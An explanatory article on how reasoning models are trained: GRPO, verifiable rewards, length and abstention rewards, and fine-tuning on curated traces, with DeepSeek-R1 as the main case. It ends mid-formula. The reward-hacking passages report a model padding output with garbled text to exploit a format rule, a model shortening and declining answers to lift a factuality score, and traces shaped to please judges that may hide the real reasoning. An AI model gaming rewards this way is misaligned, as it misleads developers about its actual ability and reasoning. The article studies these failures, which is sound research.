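# Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on reasoning traces and preference training for shaping reasoning models, and what each costs

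## How reasoning models are trained to behave

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI made such models widely known with o1-preview in September 2024, and other laboratories soon followed. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. A model that writes out intermediate steps can therefore use them when it produces the answer. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, defines reasoning in language models as producing intermediate steps before a final answer. This definition applies whether or not anything like human thought occurs inside the model.

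The text before the answer is the reasoning trace. Suppose a user asks how long a train was moving if it left at 14:50, arrived at 17:20 and stood still for 25 minutes on the way. A reasoning model might write this trace:

> From 14:50 to 17:20 is 3 hours 30 minutes. Wait, 14:50 to 17:50 would be 3 hours, so to 17:20 it is 2 hours 30 minutes. Take off the 25-minute stop: 2 hours 5 minutes. Check: 14:50 plus 2:05 is 16:55, plus 25 minutes is 17:20. Good.

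In a chain-of-thought training example, the reasoning comes first and the answer, such as "2 hours 5 minutes", follows. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training on chains of thought, compares this order with the reverse, in which the model answers first and explains afterwards. Answering first is quicker, but the model can't break a hard problem into easier parts before answering.

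### What developers try to shape

A behaviour here means any regular feature of how a model reasons or answers. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows several of them. Stronger models have since overtaken it, but it remains a useful example because *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training stage by stage. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that September. One researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), that the model had been "quite influential" among colleagues.

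Correctness comes first, but a correct answer can still be too long or hard to read. Every token takes computation each time someone uses the model, and DeepSeek conceded that R1 still wrote far too much in reply to simple questions. R1-Zero, a related experimental model, was sometimes hard to read because it mixed English and Chinese within a single trace.

Developers also want the model to check its own work, as it does in the train example at "Wait" and again at "Check". DeepSeek tracked this in R1-Zero by counting words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", which became five to seven times as frequent over training. The measure is crude, since a model can write "wait" and then change nothing.

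A developer may also want the model to consider in its trace whether a request falls under a safety rule, and which one, before it helps or refuses. Sometimes the model should abstain. If the user had left out the length of the stop, the model should point out the missing figure. If a question needs a live timetable and the model has no search tool, it should say so. Rewarding correct answers does not by itself teach a model to abstain. DeepSeek's reward for maths was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, an honest "I cannot tell" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1.

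### Judging the answer or judging the trace

Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. For the train question, a short program compares "2 hours 5 minutes" with the reference answer. A program or model that checks answers in this way is called a verifier. For code, the verifier runs the model's program against a set of tests. Outcome supervision is inexpensive and its scores are hard to dispute, but it needs questions whose answers a verifier can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is difficult to determine.

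Checking only the final answer also ignores the steps that led to it, so a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancel out can earn full marks. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) criticize early reasoning benchmarks for this and want feedback on the solution trace. Chen and colleagues describe a related fault, unfaithfulness, in which the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the final answer gives another.

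Process supervision scores the trace itself, often step by step. In the train example, a process judge would mark the first sentence wrong and the second right. Such a judge is hard to find. People are slow, and a trained judge model has flaws that the model in training can exploit, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, whether they scored outcomes or processes, and added that retraining them would take a lot of computation.

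In practice, developers mix the two. During R1's last stage of training, DeepSeek based the reward for helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It based the reward for harmlessness on both the summary and the trace, since harmful content can appear in either. DeepSeek also scored the trace by the proportion of its words in the target language, which doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

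### Whose text the model learns from

Training methods also differ in where the training text comes from. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy. Training is on-policy when the current model writes the text, and off-policy when the text comes from another model, a person or an earlier version of the same model. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model during training, including both the trace and the answer.

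An expert's solution to the train problem would probably go straight to 2 hours 30 minutes. A model that imitates this solution learns what to write after a correct first line, but in use the model has to continue from its own first line, which may be wrong. Small early errors can then grow along the chain, a problem that Chen and colleagues call error accumulation. On-policy text, which the model generates itself, contains its actual mistakes, so training can act on them. However, the model has to generate new text throughout training, whereas a file of expert traces can be reused.

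The line between on-policy and off-policy training isn't entirely sharp. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model once per batch. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since it generated the rollouts, though most people would still call this on-policy.

On-policy training also doesn't require a reward at the end of each rollout. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model built to run on a user's own device, describes on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes the rollouts and a stronger teacher model supplies a target for every token, given what the student has written so far.

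### The standard recipe

Developers usually train reasoning models in two steps. The first is trace fine-tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect gold-standard traces, written by experts or stronger models and usually checked, and train the model to raise the probability of each token in them. The second step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces rollouts, each rollout receives a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the reward comes from a verifier, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

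This method grew out of how developers trained chatbots on human feedback. Raschka recounts that they fine-tuned a model on answers people had written, trained a reward model on people's rankings of further answers, and then optimised the fine-tuned model to score well with the reward model. For reasoning, a verifier replaces the reward model. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* gives as a reason that what people prefer to read is subjective, while a program can verify answers to maths and code problems.

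DeepSeek first trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, without fine-tuning it on example traces. The resulting model, R1-Zero, was strong at mathematics, but its output was unpleasant to read. DeepSeek then trained R1 from the same base model in four stages, alternating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice.

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of "cold-start" traces. DeepSeek sampled several traces per problem from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and used another of its models to tidy them. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model copied that style across more of the data, and people checked the results. DeepSeek described the motive as mainly product-driven, and acknowledged that the first-person style might win trust the model had not earned.
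2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format and the extra reward for keeping to one language. The model wrote 16 rollouts per question, which the GRPO algorithm scored against one another.
3. A second, much larger round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek sampled multiple responses per prompt from the stage-two model and kept only the correct ones, a procedure known as rejection sampling. That gave about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which it added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and the like.
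4. Reinforcement learning on everything together. Verifiers still scored the reasoning problems, while reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model had learned from 66,000 preference pairs, each of them two responses to one prompt with one marked as better.

Accounts of the third stage differ on which model DeepSeek fine-tuned. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes further fine-tuning of the stage-two model, but the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* lists DeepSeek-V3-Base as the starting point for both rounds of fine-tuning. If the appendix is right, the stage-two model contributed only the text it generated, which DeepSeek used to train a fresh copy of the base model.

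According to the same survey, DeepSeek could use learned preference rewards in stage four only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. Even then, DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### Measuring the result and the cost

For this kind of training, researchers most often quote scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America sets for students who excelled in an earlier round. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a verifier is trivial to write. Researchers usually report pass@1, the average share of correct answers over repeated attempts. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each question.

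AIME no longer separates the best models. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) put the top score at 98.13% in April 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on uncontaminated competitions, confirmed that AIME 2024 questions had leaked into training data. DeepSeek filtered its own data for matching passages but acknowledged that such a filter cannot catch paraphrases. Comparisons between versions of one model are safer than raw scores, because the versions share a base model and any leaked questions in its training data.

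DeepSeek tested each version of R1 during development. In the table, IF-Eval measures whether a model follows format instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers its open-ended answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training just completed | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
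| R1-Dev1 | Stage 1, cold-start traces | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Stage 2, reasoning rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Stage 3, about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Stage 4, mixed rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of its training. Fine-tuning the same base model on a few thousand reasoning traces raised its score to 59.0%, but those traces came from R1-Zero, so this result depended on earlier reinforcement learning. The last training stage barely changed the AIME score but added 25 points on AlpacaEval.

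Making the reasoning readable may have lowered accuracy. R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on a Chinese olympiad paper by 88.1% to 78.8%, and on graduate-level science questions by 75.8% to 71.5%. Too much changed between the two models to attribute the lower scores to any one stage, but when DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model, coding scores fell slightly and maths scores stayed about the same.

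FLOPs and GPU-hours measure the computing resources that such training uses. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOPs measures how much calculation a training run involved. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, so eight processors running for three hours make 24 GPU-hours. A processor that is idle while the longest rollout in a batch finishes adds GPU-hours but no FLOPs. Neither unit includes the work of the annotators who rewrote and checked traces for R1, or the work of collecting problems with reliable answers.

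For example, a developer who wants shorter traces can reward rollouts that are both short and correct, or collect concise traces for the model to imitate. The developer could also take pairs of correct responses and mark the shorter as preferred, or have a terse teacher model score every token the student writes. The developer then needs to know which of these training signals produces the wanted behaviour with the least compute, data and human labour.

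## The case for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires a developer to score responses, but not to write good ones. For many hard problems, checking an answer is far easier than producing a solution worth imitating. DeepSeek concluded in *DeepSeek-R1* that strong reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and much less on large-scale human annotation.

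### From rollouts to an update

DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In each training step, the model writes a group of rollouts for the same question, and a verifier scores them. The algorithm computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than the group's average. It then updates the model to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually estimates advantages with a second neural network about as large as the model itself, but GRPO doesn't need one.

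Suppose the model attempts the train question eight times. Two rollouts end with "2 hours 5 minutes" and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO computes the advantage of rollout *i* from its reward *r* as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the size of the group. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Rare results count for more. If only one rollout in eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, and if only one were wrong, that one would get −2.65.

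If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question, however much text it wrote. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, observed that rewards become nearly constant when a model is too strong or too weak for its training set. Training therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and problems it never solves are a serious obstacle.

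GRPO then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio ρ is the probability of rollout *o* for question *q* under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the slightly older version that generated it. The ratio starts at 1 and rises as updates make the rollout more likely. Because the objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage, it grows when good rollouts become more likely or bad ones become less likely.

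The clip limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. With ε at 0.2, a correct rollout stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a wrong one stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a probability could rise to 11 times its starting value before the limit applied, and there was no lower limit. DeepSeek warned that smaller values block learning from many tokens, while larger ones can make training unstable.

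The last term is an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. DeepSeek computed it as

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

which is 0 when the two models give the rollout the same probability and positive otherwise. The weight β was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point.

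Implementations usually apply the ratio and the clip to each token separately, but they give every token in a rollout the same advantage. The feedback therefore doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a rollout. If a correct rollout begins with "3 hours 30 minutes" and then catches the mistake, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. The method relies on many rollouts to correct for this. A sentence that appears mostly in failed rollouts becomes less likely overall, even if it also appears in some successful ones.

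### Rewarding more than correctness

Nothing in the objective requires the reward to measure correctness alone. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used it to make traces shorter. Their reward for a response *y* is

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\,\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{length}(y) - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

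The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct rollouts for the same question, so a long trace on a hard problem isn't compared with a short trace on an easy one. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how much length matters. With α at 0.1, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.95, one a standard deviation shorter gets about 0.97, and one a standard deviation longer gets about 0.93. Even the longest correct response gets at least 0.9, so it always scores higher than a wrong answer, however short. A group of eight correct rollouts also becomes useful again, because the rewards now differ by length.

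Arora and Zanette used PPO and took each rollout's advantage to be its reward minus the average reward of the others. They did not divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, because that can cancel α out. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. With GRPO's division, the shortest response has an advantage of √3, or 1.73, whatever the value of α. A correct answer got the same advantage in the example with two successes out of eight, so shortening an easy answer would count as much as solving a hard problem. When they tried GRPO's normalisation, length fell quickly and accuracy fell with it.

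They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, and trained it for only 100 steps. With α at 0.1 they got these results on AIME 2024, on the MATH500 set of competition-style problems, and on the school-level problems of GSM8K:

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Tokens saved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
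| AIME 2024 | 13,173 | 10,893 | 17% | 55.7% | 51.3% | 4.4 |
| MATH500 | 4,044 | 2,824 | 30% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,626 | 813 | 50% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 0.9 |

Training shortens responses most on the easiest problems, which is what a developer would want. The original model wrote more than a page on 1 + 1, digressing into Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms. After training with α at 0.4, it wrote only a few sentences, but its GSM8K accuracy fell to 82.3%.

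The AIME result is the least certain. The paper's introduction reports a slight gain in accuracy on AIME, but that matches the milder setting of 0.05, which scored 56.0%. Some of the 4.4-point difference is probably noise, because the test has only 30 questions and the stricter setting of 0.2 scored 53.3%, better than 0.1. The penalty explains only part of the reduction in length, since reinforcement learning with α at 0 already shortened responses by 11% on AIME and by 17% on the other two tests.

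*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a different length reward, which subtracts the share of the response that comes after the first correct answer. In the train example, the model first reaches "2 hours 5 minutes" just before it writes "Check", so the check lowers its reward, but the earlier "Wait", which led to the right answer, does not. The penalty favours corrections over double-checking, although the model can't determine beforehand whether a check will find a mistake.

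After a short round of fine-tuning and then GRPO with this reward, Qwen3-8B generated 28% fewer tokens across seven benchmarks, and its average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. Qwen3-32B generated 40% fewer, and its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different accuracy losses of 1.6 and 2.5 points.) On the 8B model, the reward alone cut tokens by about 24%, while fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct responses cut them by 9% and hardly affected accuracy. But that kind of fine-tuning can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Arora and Zanette tried it on their 7B model with about 2,500 responses, the model's AIME score dropped to 20.0%.

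Rewards can also teach a model to abstain, but a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else doesn't. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a correct short answer, 0 for a wrong one, 0.1 for declining to answer and −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. Under this rule, guessing earns more on average than declining only if the guess has more than a 10% chance of being right. They also made a quarter of the maths problems in the training set unanswerable.

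Training raised the share of unanswerable maths problems that Qwen3-4B recognised from 5.5% to 78.1%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%. But its score on AIME 2024 fell from 62.5% to 55.0%, which Wang, Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the quality of their training data. The other model they trained, MiMo-7B, improved on AIME.

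MiMo learned to abstain long before it learned to answer more accurately. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 steps, and its accuracy began to climb only after that. Declining is easier to learn than new facts, and GRPO's normalisation may also have contributed. If one rollout in eight declines and the other seven guess wrong, normalisation turns the 0.1 reward for declining into an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. A developer who gives a behaviour a small reward can therefore encourage it strongly.

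### Learning without example traces

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a template instead of example traces. The template set out a format of reasoning and then an answer, each between its own tags, and DeepSeek deliberately left out any instructions on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, more than five million in total.

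R1-Zero's final AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers per question and took the most common one. Both scores were well above the average human competitor's. The model's responses also grew longer throughout training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. In one much-quoted trace, an intermediate version breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts its derivation again. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout, so its description of the growth in length as driven entirely from within the model is a little too strong.

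DeepSeek argues against starting from human examples because people leave out much of what a model needs. A written solution usually shows the finished derivation without the false starts, second thoughts or checks. A model that imitates such solutions doesn't learn to reconsider or check its work, and DeepSeek thinks its performance can't go far beyond that of the people it imitates. A model trained by reinforcement learning without human examples can keep any line of reasoning that leads to correct answers, including ones a person wouldn't have written, and can learn from its own mistakes.

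The claim that R1-Zero needed no example traces is true only of its training after the base model. The base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in the training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it didn't add these on purpose. According to DeepSeek, this training allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. R1-Zero therefore shows that a developer can skip the example traces if the base model is good enough, but it doesn't show what would happen with a worse one.

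The same freedom led to the unreadable traces. The reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning, so mixing languages did not lower it. Training only on problems with checkable answers also left R1-Zero weak at writing and open-ended questions.

### Reinforcement learning at a trillion parameters

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), mainly at Renmin University of China and the Chinese company Ant Group, tried the same approach on a model with one trillion parameters in *Ring-Zero*. The model uses 63 billion of those parameters for any one token. For comparison, they also trained a model with 104 billion parameters in the same way.

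The large model gained much more. It scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the small one scored 71.7% after 5,200. On AIME 2026, a more recent test, the scores after this first stage were 84.2% and 65.3%. Two further stages raised the large model's AIME 2026 score to 92.5%. Tang and colleagues call that comparable to frontier models, which is generous, since their own table lists GPT-5.5 at 98.3% on the same test. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, GPT-5.5 scored 91.4% and the large model 72.7%.

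The main problem was length. At first, Tang and colleagues summed the training signal over all tokens without dividing by rollout length, so a correct response twice as long had about twice the influence. They chose this because a base model writes short answers and they wanted longer ones. But the responses kept growing, even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. In tests on the smaller model, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled response length and barely improved the reward.

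The format reward also had a loophole. An early version required tags only around the reasoning, and the smaller model began adding endless garbled text after its answer. Responses grew much longer while the reward stayed flat. The team fixed this by requiring a second pair of tags around the answer, with nothing after them.

Very long traces also made training unstable, because one program generated the rollouts, another computed the updates, and small differences in their arithmetic accumulated. On the smaller model, a run that didn't correct for these differences collapsed within about 800 steps. A run without the penalty for drift also collapsed, so this penalty, though called optional, can matter a good deal when training starts from a base model.

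Tang and colleagues dealt with both problems by starting again from the original base model. They sampled several rollouts per question from the trained model, kept the shortest correct one, had the model cut whatever it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. This raised the AIME 2026 score from 84.2% to 88.1%. They then resumed reinforcement learning, this time dividing each rollout's contribution by its length and leaving out the drift penalty. No person wrote any of the traces, but the final model learned partly by imitating an earlier version of itself. Another model, Qwen, also judged whether answers were correct once the problems became too hard for simple answer matching.

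The traces were more readable than R1-Zero's. The trillion-parameter model began dividing its traces into numbered steps on its own, whereas the smaller one needed a special reward for this. A judge model rated the larger model's traces clearer than those of four competitors on 90 AIME problems. On problems that all five solved, it used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. Not all of its traces are rigorous. In one, the model concludes that the question must contain an error, guesses what its author meant, and writes "I'll wing it and go with 2". This trace would still receive full reward if the reference answer is 2.

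*Ring-Zero* also qualifies the claim that reinforcement learning has no ceiling. Tang and colleagues measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem was correct. This figure rose early in training and then levelled off, while the accuracy of single attempts kept rising. They conclude that training first uncovers abilities dormant in the base model and then makes them more reliable, but can't supply mathematics missing from the pretraining data. The 104-billion-parameter model scored 65.3% on AIME 2026 after its own reinforcement learning, but 78.0% when it was instead fine-tuned on traces from a teacher model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

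### Rewards on the trace and reward hacking

A developer who cares how the model reaches its answers can also score the trace, and two groups have tested ways to do this.

Wang, Su and colleagues scored each trace on confidence, relevance and coherence. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. Relevance measures how well the trace fits the question, any documents supplied with it, and the answer. Coherence is a rating of the text by a separate reward model with 70 billion parameters. They combined the three scores with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and added the resulting advantage to the usual one for correct answers. The table shows accuracy in percent after GRPO training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

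| Model and test | Before training | Answer reward | Trace reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 38.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 46.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.0 | 43.9 | 57.6 | 56.6 |

Scoring the trace helped in most of the tests, and combining the two rewards usually matched or nearly matched the better one. (The paper's headline 8.8-point gain on MATH500 came from training on preference pairs, not from reinforcement learning.) But the answer reward did little here. It left Qwen3-8B's AIME score unchanged and lowered its GPQA score, so these runs are a poor guide to how a trace reward would compare with answer-only training that works as well as R1-Zero's did. Most of the trace score also comes from a large neural judge, the kind of reward that DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks.

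Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy rather than style. For questions that need a long answer, a judge model split the response into individual claims and checked each one against reference documents. The response earned the main reward only if every claim passed. They tried this on the whole trace, on the final answer alone, and on a summary of the reasoning that the model wrote afterwards.

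Checking the whole trace took a lot of resources and gave mixed results. It helped on Facts Grounding, where the model answers from a document, but hurt on LongFact, where the model has to rely on its own knowledge. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that the judge treated tentative steps as final claims. This could happen in the train example, where the first sentence, "3 hours 30 minutes", is false. A judge that requires every claim to be true would give the whole trace no reward, even though the model corrects itself in the next sentence. Such training would teach the model to stop writing down its first thoughts.

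They therefore chose to check the summary, but even this had no consistent advantage over checking the answer alone. For example, it raised MiMo's LongFact score from 43.0% to 51.5% but lowered its score on FactScore, another test of factual accuracy, from 21.2% to 10.0%.

More generally, a model trained to write traces that a judge approves of may produce traces that reveal less about how it actually reaches its answers.

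Reward hacking is a risk for any reward that measures the desired behaviour imperfectly. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rollouts more likely whatever the reason for their score, so if a judge overrates some kind of response, the model learns to produce more of it. The claim-by-claim reward shows a mild form of this. A short answer has fewer claims that could be wrong, and after training on the final answer alone, Qwen3-4B made 5.2 claims per response on FactScore instead of 16.6. It also declined about 30% of the questions, which the test counts as accurate. Its score rose from 5.0% to 44.0%, partly for these reasons, but the share of individual claims that were true also rose, from 28.7% to 52.2%. Wang, Yang and colleagues had included a penalty for uninformative answers, but it didn't keep the responses long.

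Fixed rules are harder to exploit than a judge model, though the garbled text in *Ring-Zero* came from a gap in a fixed rule. Such rules also cover only some of what developers want. DeepSeek says it couldn't build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human-annotated examples and a short run of reinforcement learning. It regards scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

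## The case for fine-tuning on curated traces

A developer who can't define a reward for some behaviour can often still collect examples of it. Trace fine-tuning trains the model directly on those examples. It also works on problems the model has never solved, where every rollout fails and GRPO therefore provides no training signal. But it requires a person or another model that can produce text worth imitating.

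### A target for every token

Each training example consists of a question *q* and a gold-standard trace with its answer, which together form a sequence of tokens *z*. At each position the model gives a probability to every token it could write next. The loss measures how improbable the model found the tokens that actually follow:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid q, z_{<t})$$

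A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training raises the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, and lowers the scores of the alternatives. Tokens with a high probability therefore change the model very little, and most of the learning comes from tokens with a low one.

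A trace of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 such corrections, while a rollout of the same length usually gets a single reward. In the train example, the trace continues with "Wait" after a false first sentence. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write "Wait" at that point, even if it would never have done so on its own. Reinforcement learning can reward the word only after the model happens to write it. But fine-tuning also makes the false sentence more likely, as reinforcement learning does. Developers can leave chosen tokens out of the sum, which is called loss masking. They normally mask the question, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

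Some tokens in a reasoning trace are more useful for training than others. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut about 20% of the tokens from their training data, all from the middle of the traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average score on AIME 2024, MATH500 and the GPQA science questions rose from 73.5% to 75.2%. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on a different set of 100,000 traces, rose from 65.8% to 67.5%. The gains are small, but the cuts clearly did no harm, and Hwang and colleagues think the middle of a trace consists largely of detours and repeated checks.

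Other cuts did lower scores. Keeping only the beginnings of the traces reduced the 8B model's score to 62.2%, and keeping only the ends reduced it to 59.9%. When another language model, Claude, condensed the traces for the 32B model, its average fell to 60.1%, perhaps because the rewriting broke the connections between steps.

### Building the training set

The developer first chooses problems. For *s1*, an early and much-copied example, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 problems from 59,000. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reused these problems, describes them as drawn from 16 sources and filtered for quality and difficulty. An easy problem teaches the student model little, because the model already assigns high probability to most of the solution.

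Each problem then needs a trace. Human experts can write one, but Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) note in *Didactic to Constructive* that a solution to a very hard problem could cost more than $1,000. Most developers instead have a stronger reasoning model, the teacher, solve the problem and record what it writes. Before such teachers were openly available, some developers built traces by search. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe one such project in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. It grew a tree of partial solutions, scored each branch, and turned a path through the tree into a trace containing a mistake followed by backtracking.

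The next step is to check the traces. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) took 300,000 maths problems with known answers and collected a response to each from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A third model compared the responses with the reference answers, and the researchers kept the 242,000 problems that both teachers had solved. Like outcome supervision generally, this check passes bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. The researchers also told the third model to accept a response that offered several answers if one of them was right.

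Many developers then tidy the traces. They often have another model correct the grammar and put the steps into a consistent format, according to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025). Developers then train the student on the tidied traces, usually making several passes over a small dataset.

It is unclear how much the checking matters. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on choices like these. Collecting several traces for each problem helped, but none of the methods they tried for filtering out bad answers helped significantly, perhaps because a trace with a wrong answer can still show a useful way of working. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 was better at solving the problems.

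### Why polished solutions teach poorly

Human experts write for readers who can fill in gaps. A textbook solution goes straight from "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" to the result. A model trained on this text learns to produce the result at that point without any working, although it may need the working to get the result right. Mendes and colleagues call these gaps didactic shortcuts. Like DeepSeek, they also point out that expert solutions leave out false starts and corrections.

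They demonstrated the problem with 417 AIME questions from 1985 to 2023, each of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Fine-tuning on human solutions from an online maths community made the model worse at new problems than before, although it did very well on the problems it had trained on. Showing the model only the final answer and having it write its own justification also failed, because the problems were too hard for it to find a valid solution even when it knew the answer.

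Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) has the model rewrite each human solution before learning from it. A frozen copy of the model reads the solution, then works through the problem as if for the first time, with instructions not to skip anything. Models that already write long traces need an extra step, because the copy keeps mentioning the solution it has read and rarely corrects itself. For these models, the ordinary model, which hasn't seen the solution, proposes each token. The token stays if the copy gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, the copy supplies a token instead. For the AIME questions, the rewritten solutions were on average four times as long as the human ones.

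Rewriting creates a new fault. A model that knows the answer can bend its derivation until it comes out right, and in one case it simply ignored the irrational part of a number that didn't fit. DAIL counters this with a second frozen copy, which sees only the final answer and a list of numbers from the solution. This copy tends to jump from one number to the next without justification. Training then minimises

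$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\Big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{solution}}) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{numbers}})\Big)\right]$$

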